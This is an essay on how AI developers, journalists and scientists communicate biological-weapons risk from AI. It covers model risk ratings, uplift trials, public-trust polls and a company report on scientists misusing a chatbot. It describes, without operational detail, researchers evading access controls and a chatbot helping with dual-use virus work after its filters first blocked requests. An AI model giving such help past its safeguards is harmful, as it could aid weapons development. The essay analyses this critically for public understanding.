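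These statements are good evidence that the people who made them were sincere, but much weaker evidence that the danger is as large as they think. Hubinger's figure is a rough personal estimate. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

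Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were mainly worried about AI systems that people can't control, and Coxon's warning was not about biological weapons. Someone could accept everything they wrote and learn nothing about whether a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory.

### "Medium" risk in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and rated its risk as "medium" for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company's own scale ran from low through medium and high to critical, and its rules allowed a release only if the rating was medium or lower. In the system card, OpenAI reported that o1 could help experts with planning related to known biological threats, but did not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because they would still lack the laboratory skills.

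The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025), an article by researchers who study bioterrorism, criticizes the media for quickly reporting that the model had "meaningfully contributed" to the risk of weapons. That phrase doesn't specify whom the model could help or with what. But the article is too dismissive. It calls the risks trivial and gives the example of an untrained person searching a public genetic database more quickly, whereas OpenAI's finding was about experts and planning.

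The label "medium" could mean a moderate chance of an attack, a moderate number of deaths or a moderate amount of help from the model, and readers had to look up the company's scale to find out which. A sentence on who could do what with the model, and what they still could not do, would have been harder to misreport.

### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. In the announcement, which Ho and Berg quote, the company called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. TIME reported that the newest models might be capable of helping terrorists, and quoted Anthropic's chief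 scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

TIME kept the doubt, but the doubt is easy to lose when someone shortens the sentence:

| Wording | What it claims | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out that the model would help a novice" | The tests have not settled the question | Existing evidence good enough to settle it |
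| "The model could help a novice" | Either that it might be able to help or that it is able to | Depends on which meaning the speaker intended |
| "The model can help a novice" | The model has this ability | Good evidence that novices do no better with it |

When people repeat a warning as a stronger claim, they have usually misunderstood the word "could". A cautious speaker uses it to mean "might, for all we know", but a listener can easily take it to mean "would be able to", and then shortening it to "can" seems harmless.

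Amodei later gave a stronger, though still hedged, reason for the same decision. In May 2025 Anthropic had said it was acting because it could not rule out the danger. According to Amodei's essay, it added the new safeguards because its tests had shown by mid-2025 that language models might be helping substantially with several parts of the work, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

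The essay doesn't explain what counted as success. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that may be the source. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures. If Amodei meant these trials, the people who "succeeded" had only written better plans.

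It is reasonable to take precautions on weak evidence. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model would give a novice serious help. If it does this for ten models, each with exactly a 10% chance, it should expect nine of them not to give that help. The safeguards could still be justified by the damage that the tenth might do. But if the developer announces each time that the model can provide such help, the public will count nine false alarms. The public would have no reason to count any if the developer had truthfully said each time that it couldn't rule this out.

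A probability high enough to justify a filter may therefore be much too low to justify telling the public that a model is dangerous.

### What outsiders could check

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. Outsiders could best judge the published sets of questions with fixed answers, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Low scores on these would have been reassuring, but models had already scored very high on most of them, and those results were hard to interpret.

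The companies gave too little detail about most of their other tests. For example, in its planning trial, Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people with only the internet, which was 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which no model could have reached if the highest possible score was 100%. Anthropic had not said what the highest possible score was, though publishing it would not have helped an attacker.

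Ho and Berg wrote that outsiders had to "take what the labs say on trust" on such questions. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. The tests made it plausible that chatbots could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, and could not rule it out, but they did not provide strong evidence for it. This supports adding the safeguards and the original wording of the announcement, but not the shorter version with "can".

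The companies that warned the public had also given critics the most to examine. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg knew of none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Treating a company's silence as a sign of safety would therefore have favored the companies that had disclosed the least.

Sceptics can have interests as well. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Peppin worked for Cohere's research arm, and another author worked at Mistral. Both companies sell general-purpose models, and the paper recommends paying more attention to AI built for biology, rather than to all general-purpose models. Most of the other authors came from universities or the Ada Lovelace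 Institute, a research organisation, so these company ties are a reason to judge the paper by its evidence, as one would a paper from Anthropic, rather than to reject it.

That evidence was reasonable for its time. Peppin and colleagues found three studies that compared people using a chatbot with people using only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough information to judge whether it was more than chance. An earlier, more alarming student exercise had no internet-only group.

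The finding that chatbots add little to what people can learn from the internet is out of date. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were far more accurate than novices without it. Later evidence is more consistent with the other main argument, that information is only one part of making a weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit from chatbots, though it tested only the models of that time. Anyone who cites the 2024 paper as evidence about today's chatbots is relying on tests of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

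Anthropic has also published results that did not help its case. It describes a small 2024 laboratory experiment in which people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet. All eight participants did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. It then helped pay for the much larger 2025 trial, in which few people in either group completed the core tasks. The tasks in the small experiment were fairly basic, so the results don't contradict each other, but the hint now looks weak. A company interested only in alarming people would have had little reason to pay for the larger trial or mention the smaller one.

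### Trust in companies and government

The results of polls about AI depend on how the questions are worded. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people choose a middle answer if there is one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. In all five, however, more people had negative views than positive ones.

The most useful poll on whether people think AI companies are honest about risk is the research firm Morning Consult's May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the wording of the statements used in the survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses of every kind.

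| Source | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laughlin | AI companies "are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products" | 13% agreed |
| Laughlin | AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks" | 33% agreed |
| Laughlin | Whether various groups can be trusted to use AI responsibly (share saying yes minus share saying no) | AI companies −14, federal government −28 |
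| Gallup | How much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 76% said no |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% said no |

None of these questions measured whether people would believe a company that warned about its own product. The 13% figure also doesn't mean the other 87% consider the companies dishonest, because agreement was low throughout the survey. Even the most popular criticism, about misinformation, drew agreement from only 39%.

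Still, a third of Americans suspect AI companies of downplaying risks, while critics such as Sacks accuse them of exaggerating. The survey included no statement about exaggeration, so it can't show which suspicion is more common. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. People who think this may well believe a warning but still distrust the company that gives it, and they might ask why it is selling the model at all.

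According to Laughlin, about three-quarters of Americans either don't know AI companies such as Anthropic or have no view of them. Trust in AI companies also varies with income. On balance, adults earning at least $100,000 trusted them to use AI responsibly (+11), while those earning less than $50,000 did not (−22). A company that tests a warning on its own staff and customers may misjudge how others will receive it.

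Having the government make the announcement might not help, because Americans trust the federal government to use AI responsibly even less than they trust AI companies to do so. This distrust is consistent with the demand for more regulation, since someone can doubt that officials use AI well and still want them to restrain the companies. The 2001 anthrax attacks also showed how quickly people can stop trusting official advice.

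### Experiments on candour

Speakers often leave out doubts because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, and others also read that the figure was uncertain, either as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

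This supports giving a range wherever one exists. A speaker who says "AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62" should lose little trust, and the listener learns that the chatbot may have been no help. A general disclaimer is much less effective. Amodei wrote near the start of his essay that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Much later he wrote that there was "a serious risk of a major attack", which is a statement about likelihood, and someone who reads only that passage won't see the disclaimer.

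A fact that weakens the speaker's case is harder to admit than uncertainty about a number. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied the effects of admitting such facts in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or open information about its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing.

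In a warning about AI, a finding that makes the danger look smaller is the equivalent of a bad feature. For example, the 2025 trial found no clear benefit. If the vaccine result carries over, reporting such a finding would make people somewhat less inclined to support new safeguards and more inclined to believe the speaker next time. But the speakers in these experiments were not companies describing their own products. A cynical listener might see a company's candour as a sales technique, and researchers have not yet shown how common that reaction is.

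Most evidence about repeated false alarms comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had proved false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. The effect may depend on what people are told with each warning. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made participants less likely to follow advice, but slightly reducing the number did not help much. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions.

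Everyone can see within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but there is no set time for judging a warning that AI might help someone make a weapon. In his 2023 testimony, which *Propaganda or Science* quotes, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That period ended in 2026. His warning was about what models might become able to do, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove him wrong. But people who remember only that a company boss predicted disaster may count it against him.

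### Belief and compliance

A speaker can often get people to act without giving them good reason to believe. Frightening messages change attitudes and behaviour a little on average, but the main reviews did not measure whether people trusted the speaker afterwards. A speaker may win support for a bill by changing "cannot rule out" to "can", quoting an insider's estimate of human extinction in a story about biology, or citing several newspapers that all report the same unpublished company result. These methods raise compliance at most, and people may not believe later warnings if they discover what the speaker left out.

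The experiments provide direct but limited evidence that speakers can protect trust by stating uncertainty as a range and disclosing facts that weaken their case. Both practices may lose the speaker some support in the short term.

Other practices give people better reasons to believe a warning, although researchers have not tested their effect on trust in AI companies. A developer can let outsiders test its models and publish the results, including failures. It can accept visible costs, such as paying for filters or for a trial that might contradict its claims. It can also give each forecast a date and a test, then ask someone independent to judge the result. The 2023 forecast would be a good place to start. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were approaching the necessary knowledge or might already have it, which leaves open whether the forecast came true. Someone other than Anthropic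 should also judge that.

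## Do warnings about biology turn people against biologists?

When an AI company warns that its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the people in its examples are often scientists. Readers may come to suspect biologists in general, including those whose advice they would need in an outbreak. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The available evidence is a handful of warnings, retellings of them by journalists and experts, and polls designed for other purposes.

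### Five research projects

The most discussed recent case is Anthropic's report on misuse of its models, published on 10 September 2026. Most of it covers spying, propaganda, fraud and conventional weapons, but one part describes five cases in which, according to Anthropic, people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

| Subject | Why the work could be useful or dangerous | What Claude did |
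|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | It could help vaccine makers or make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was to carry it out | Filters blocked the first requests; Claude later helped to edit the research |
| Bird flu | It could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain or create one | Gave mostly clerical help with an early plan |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | The focus was on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help to strengthen one | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
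| Animal venoms | The aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the toxins can paralyse | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins |
| Toxins and a viral protein | The stated aims were largely medical, but the researcher wanted progress reports to stay vague about the agents | Helped with the design work and the reports |

The chikungunya project was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, often to learn how it might change in nature.

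Anthropic said it was withholding the names of the institutions, the countries, the research techniques and "the specific biological agents". But it named chikungunya and bird flu a few paragraphs away, and described some of the methods. It may have meant only that it was withholding particular strains or genes. Readers who take the statement literally will still see a contradiction, and may then doubt the company's account of evidence that nobody outside the company can see.

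The company was more careful about the people. It called them "working scientists" and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It left out their names because identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk. In the two toxin cases, it closed the accounts for breaking its rules on which countries may use Claude, which is not evidence of weapons work.

Anthropic also argued that sophisticated attackers exploit dual use to maintain "plausible deniability", and that researchers may not know the real purpose of their own work. Its example was the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This history is a good reason to look beyond a scientist's stated aims. But if readers accept that a medical purpose may be a cover story and that a sincere scientist may be an unwitting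 participant, an innocent researcher has almost no way to remove their suspicion.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the most useful fact for judging biologists as a group, though it appears near the end. Anthropic did not say how many of the rest worried it. It chose the five published cases as illustrations, so they can't show what share of biologists use Claude for anything dangerous.

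### From the report to the headlines

Anthropic had said that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, but several outlets presented a possible use, developing bioweapons, as the research's established purpose. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) both did so in their headlines.

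Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* opens with scientists "using its AI models to create potential biological weapons". Anthropic's statement that it did not allege harmful intent comes in the last paragraph, so anyone who read only the beginning would miss it. Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors plotting virus experiments* (2026) calls the same people "researchers" in its summary.

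Other outlets kept some of the doubt. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* includes "possible", and the headline on an Associated Press story published by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, includes "could". But the Associated Press story's first sentence attributed the activity to "bad actors", a fair description of the fraudsters elsewhere in Anthropic's report, but one that here also covered the biologists.

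A headline can also mislead by combining two true statements. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* includes the company's statement about intent in the article, but the full headline also mentions "Iran-linked cases", which were separate cases of propaganda, surveillance and research on American naval forces. Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that Iran was behind the possible biological weapons efforts.

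The word "blocked" was misleading in a different way. Claude helped with all five projects at some point, and Anthropic closed the accounts after investigating. One banned operator returned within days. Readers who believed the company had stopped five plots would have been too suspicious of the scientists and would also have overestimated the safeguards.

In *Anthropic report*, a careful retelling, the physician and journalist Gounder (2026) collected the best expert objections to the alarming interpretation. But she wrongly described the orthopoxvirus application as a plan to alter the viruses "so they could better dodge immune defenses", whereas Anthropic described an explicit focus on weakening them. Anthropic may have encouraged this mistake by calling the project an "immune-evasion" application in its summary and mentioning the focus on weakening only much later.

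Gounder reported that most of the 35 research efforts were ordinary science. The stories by Engadget, FOX Business and the Associated Press left this out. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, also left it out, though it otherwise explained the company's uncertainty well.

These comparisons show what journalists wrote, and nobody has tested what their readers came to believe about biologists.

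### Three expert readings

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, reviewed the report before its release. He told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop such weapons, so the United States must deny "their researchers" access to the most capable models.

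Weber went further than the report did. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, told the same newspaper that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was "meant to be weaponised", and Volz quoted no further evidence from Weber about the five projects. If a country has a secret weapons programme, work at one of its military institutes deserves more suspicion than the same work elsewhere, but the phrase "their researchers" covers every scientist in three countries, most of whom presumably have nothing to do with weapons.

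Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the projects concerned pathogens that already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". The American military sponsors research on infectious diseases too, because they threaten its troops. Koblentz's point about pathogens applies better to the virus projects than to the venom work, which concerned animal toxins.

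Koblentz said it was impossible to tell from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, their institution and its funding, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in that country.

He also considered the scientists' evasion of Anthropic's controls. Secrecy can be a sign of weapons work, but scientists may just want the best tools for their research and careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity made the same point to Gounder. Anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has evaded those controls, whether they are working on a weapon or a cancer drug, so evasion alone doesn't show which. Hiding more than they need to for access, such as by describing the agents vaguely in progress reports, is better evidence of weapons work, though a scientist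 might also do that to protect an unpublished discovery.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the activity and publishing what it found. He instead criticized the US government for not requiring developers to assess their models for biological risks. Inglesby and Koblentz can both be right. A company can serve the public by disclosing ambiguous cases, provided that it and everyone who repeats the story present them as ambiguous.

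Some biologists resent the way the AI industry talks about their work. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) satirically retold recent accidents at AI companies as virus leaks from virology laboratories, and imagined the public demanding an investigation. She objected that AI companies oversee themselves while people accuse virologists of being unable to, even though virologists' work is subject to several layers of regulation. She was not replying to Anthropic's five cases in particular, and she can't speak for all biologists. But the resentment matters because AI developers need virologists to test their models.

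### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge hearings

Biologists have also warned the public about their own research. The pause in recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when eleven scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two types of experiment. Several of them worked in the field and were asking for limits on their own work. The safety rules agreed at the Asilomar conference were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents.

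The public argument came later, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of this work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted the university and invoked Frankenstein. At city council hearings in June and July 1976, biologists testified on both sides. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, opposed the laboratory, while his colleague Mark Ptashne defended the research. The council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it.

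Scientists fear this outcome when they consider speaking openly. In this case, the scientists had raised the alarm responsibly, and a local politician used their warning to stop their work. James Watson came to regret signing the letter.

The city then referred the question to a board of residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a doctor and a structural engineer. After months of questioning scientists, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the federal rules, with some extra local precautions. The council passed this as an ordinance the next month. The laboratories stayed, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

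The Cambridge episode shows that suspicion of a laboratory can be temporary, at least where residents have real power to refuse the research and time to learn about it. It doesn't show that openness always ends well. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its critics had feared, and if there had been a serious accident in 1977, people might have remembered the same letter as a confession. Cambridge was also a university city whose economy depended on research, so other places might react differently.

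### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a more drastic warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but known life uses only one form of each main type. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, spread without natural enemies and cause irreversible harm. They estimated that nobody could make such bacteria for at least a decade.

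The group included people who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most members had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating these organisms and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted limits on a few of the components. But they listed work that should continue, including most research on synthetic cells and on mirror molecules that might become medicines, and wrote, "We do not recommend any new restrictions on such research." They promised to reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe.

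A reader can accept the whole warning without thinking badly of biology, because the scientists objected to one thing that nobody had yet done and accused no one of wanting to do it.

By February 2026, several American funders had said they would not support attempts to create mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) in the magazine The Biologist. A statement from a 2025 conference named after Asilomar opposed making such organisms unless research showed convincingly that they would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject.

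However, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He considered a ban on deliberately creating mirror life "completely uncontroversial", but found it much harder to say which earlier steps should be banned. Biosecurity specialists tended to want broader restrictions, while people in medicine and biotechnology worried about losing useful research. The science was also unsettled. Early simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland said the evidence that they could escape the immune system was less certain.

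In July the same journalist wrote *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) for a popular magazine. In the full headline, scientists are "begging each other not to build" the organisms. The wording is not calm, but it presents scientists as the people trying to prevent the danger. In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), a RAND publication, explained the science to officials and estimated that mirror life might be 10 to 30 years away.

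This comparatively friendly reception may not be due to the wording, because warning about mirror life was easier in other ways. Mirror life does not exist, nobody is suspected of making it, and few people's careers depend on it. Anthropic was describing real scientists who had broken its rules. It was also a company warning about another profession, while Adamala and colleagues proposed limits on their own. People may well trust speakers more when they give something up, but no experiment has tested this with warnings about biology.

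### The scientist accused in the anthrax case

In 2001 the threat came from real attacks, the anthrax letters, and investigators suspected an insider. The following year, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army biodefence researcher, "a person of interest". Hatfill had not sent the letters, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him.

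That August the FBI named a different scientist, Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland. He had died by suicide days earlier, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence. The FBI closed the case in 2010 and maintained that he had acted alone. The next year, a National Research Council committee reported that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The committee did not judge the FBI's other evidence.

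Naming a culprit can protect a profession by confining the blame to one person, but it can also harm it if people conclude that biodefence laboratories produce the attackers they are meant to guard against. The government responded with stricter checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents, which addressed a specific weakness and let the research continue. Some scientists found the checks intrusive, but that is different from public hostility.

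Hatfill's experience supports Anthropic's decision to name nobody. But when nobody is named, readers may suspect any virologist from a country they consider hostile. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by opening with the finding about ordinary civilian science.

### What the polls can show

If warnings about biology did lasting damage to trust in scientists, long-running surveys should show it. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 how much confidence they have in the leaders of the scientific community. For most of that time, about 40% have said "a great deal". The figure moved by a few points in the 1970s but did not collapse after Asilomar or Cambridge. It was also close to 40% in both 2008 and 2010, around the time the FBI accused Ivins.

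This is evidence against a large and lasting national effect, but it can't exclude a smaller one. It also can't exclude an effect confined to biologists, because the question covers scientists of every kind, and views of physicists and astronomers may have kept the average up. Many Americans had probably never heard of the Cambridge hearings.

The closest poll on research with weapons potential is a 2013 survey by Hart Research Associates, which the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, published. It asked American adults about synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. Their main concerns were:

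- harmful creations such as biological weapons (28%)
- the morality of creating artificial life (27%)
- effects on human health (20%)
- damage to the environment (12%)

Even so, 61% wanted the research to move forward, while 34% would have banned it until its implications and risks were better understood. Majority support can evidently coexist with concern about weapons, but the published totals don't show how the people who worried most about weapons answered the second question. All of that 28% could have been among the 34% who favored a ban. The survey was also taken only once, so it can't show whether any warning, such as the dispute over bird flu papers a year earlier, had changed anyone's mind.

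A 2024 UK government survey could provide a baseline for a better comparison. *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024) reports the answers of 3,000 adults questioned by the polling company Deltapoll in August 2024, four months before the mirror life warning. The survey was the first to ask the British public about the five applications of engineering biology it covered. Repeating the questions could show how opinion has changed since then, but not whether mirror life contributed to the change.

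The largest recent change in Americans' trust in scientists came during the pandemic. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Almost all of the fall was among Republicans. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 14% to 38% over the same period, while close to nine in ten Democrats still had at least a fair amount. Overall confidence recovered slightly to 76% a year later.

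A general reaction against dangerous biology should have appeared among supporters of both parties. The difference between them suggests that politics mattered more, especially the arguments over closures, masks and vaccine mandates. But it doesn't rule out some effect from the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, because Republicans and Democrats heard different accounts of it from the politicians and news outlets they trusted. Polls can't separate the effects of these events because the same people lived through them all at once.

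There is no good causal evidence that warnings about biological weapons, with or without AI, reduce trust in biologists or support for their research. To get some, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three accounts of the same incident: one with a headline about "bad actors", one that describes the practice neutrally, or one that also mentions how much of the research was ordinary. They would then ask about trust in virologists, in scientists generally and in public health advice. If about three-quarters of people trusted scientists beforehand, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two versions would take roughly 1,200 people per version. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

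### The cost of playing down a hazard

Biologists who fear turning people against their profession may be tempted to deny that there is a problem. Rasmussen wrote of virologists, "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks." Most virologists surely take safety seriously, but experts have disagreed for years about whether some experiments on dangerous viruses are worth the risk. Adamala and colleagues point out that accidents happen fairly regularly even in high-containment laboratories, and Gounder found gaps in the American rules on risky research. A single counterexample can discredit someone who gives an absolute assurance, as officials discovered in 2001 after giving assurances about sealed mail.

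The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 is the clearest cautionary example. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin, although little evidence was then available for any detailed account. One of the organisers, Peter Daszak, led an organisation that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, and in June 2021 the journal published a fuller statement of his interests. In May 2021 David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later tested a chatbot, and 17 other scientists had called in *Science* for an investigation that took both a natural and a laboratory origin seriously.

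The letter was a mistake even if the virus came from animals, because it presented an open question as settled. Critics of virology have used it ever since as evidence that the profession protects itself. No study can measure how much the letter reduced trust, for the same reason that nobody can isolate the effect of the warnings.

The best available evidence favours openness. In vaccine experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, vague reassurance lowered trust, while openness about a vaccine's bad features raised it. The experiments concerned health authorities and vaccines, so the result may not carry over to virologists and weapons. But it doesn't support the idea that a profession protects its reputation by not mentioning hazards.

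In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the bioengineer Kaelber (2026) says that predictions of an AI-designed supervirus encourage extreme policies, and that some biologists with expertise in AI foster complacency by dismissing the danger. In his view, current tools exceed experts at some design tasks but can't invent a virus from scratch, and anyone making one would still need specialist supplies. He expects the tools to produce cures before they cause harm. A biologist who takes this position admits a real hazard without condemning the work, and would have less to retract if the tools improve than one who dismisses the danger.

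### A field, a practice or a culprit

Much of the trouble in September came from words that let readers extend a claim about a kind of research to the people who do it, and then to their whole profession. "Actor" and "plot" imply a plan. "Misuse" can mean breaking a company's terms of service or working on a weapon, and Anthropic used it for a report that included a good deal about both fraud and war. A writer can avoid this by deciding whether a sentence is about a field, a practice or a culprit, and then checking that the evidence is about the same thing.

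| The sentence is about | Evidence it needs | Wording that fits Anthropic's cases | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field | What most people in it do | "Most of the research we found was ordinary civilian science" | "Biologists are using AI to make weapons" |
| A practice | What the work could lead to | "This research could help vaccine makers or make a virus more dangerous" | "Weapons research" |
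| A culprit | What a particular person did and intended | "These scientists broke our access rules, and we don't know whether they meant harm" | "Bad actors developing bioweapons" |

A speaker can make this distinction and still criticize a practice strongly. Adamala and colleagues called for a complete stop to attempts to create mirror life, but they also named related research that should continue. Someone warning about gain-of-function research could likewise specify which experiments worry them and acknowledge the surveillance and vaccine work that uses some of the same knowledge.

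Describing intent takes the most care, since the evidence may change. Anthropic's cases could be reported in one sentence: "Anthropic closed the accounts of scientists whose research could have served medicine or weapons, and it does not know which they intended." A newspaper that used this wording would have no accusation to withdraw if investigators later cleared all five, and would not have wrongly accused the other four if one project proved to be part of a weapons programme.

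## How would a good warning be put together?

Anyone writing a public warning can draw on existing guidance, though nobody designed it for a company that is unsure what its own AI model can do.

### Three sets of guidance

The introduction to CDC's *CERC* (2018), the agency's manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, gives six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. It also recommends preparing before an emergency by testing draft messages on different groups, training spokespeople and deciding who must approve statements. CDC calls the manual "evidence-based" and says it draws on psychology, communication research and past emergencies. This evidence supports some of the principles better than it supports the manual as a whole. CDC cites an article on recovery from trauma for the claim that giving people something meaningful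 to do calms anxiety, but the introduction reports no trial comparing messages written with and without the manual. The chapters on planning, spokespeople and the media date from 2014, according to the web page for CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual*.

CDC distinguishes emergency messages from calmer kinds of communication. In "risk communication", an expert with no direct stake in the outcome helps people make a decision. In "issues management", an organisation learns of a problem before the public does, chooses when to announce it, and tries to explain and persuade. A developer that announces worrying test results for its own product is doing issues management, even if it sounds like a neutral expert. It also has less need to be first than it would in an emergency, so it has time to test its wording.

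Vincent Covello, director of the Center for Risk Communication, developed message maps in the early 1990s for speakers facing worried or angry people. A map is a grid that answers one question for one audience. It contains three key messages, each with three supporting facts. Together, the key messages should be no longer than 27 words and take no more than nine seconds to say. American health agencies adopted the method after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

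The 27-word limit comes from the average length of printed quotations in ten years of American news coverage of emergencies. That average indicates how much journalists are likely to use, but it doesn't measure what audiences will understand. Covello recommends checking each map with outside experts and then with people like the intended audience. However, when he set out the method in 2006, he reported no trial comparing maps with other ways of preparing a speaker.

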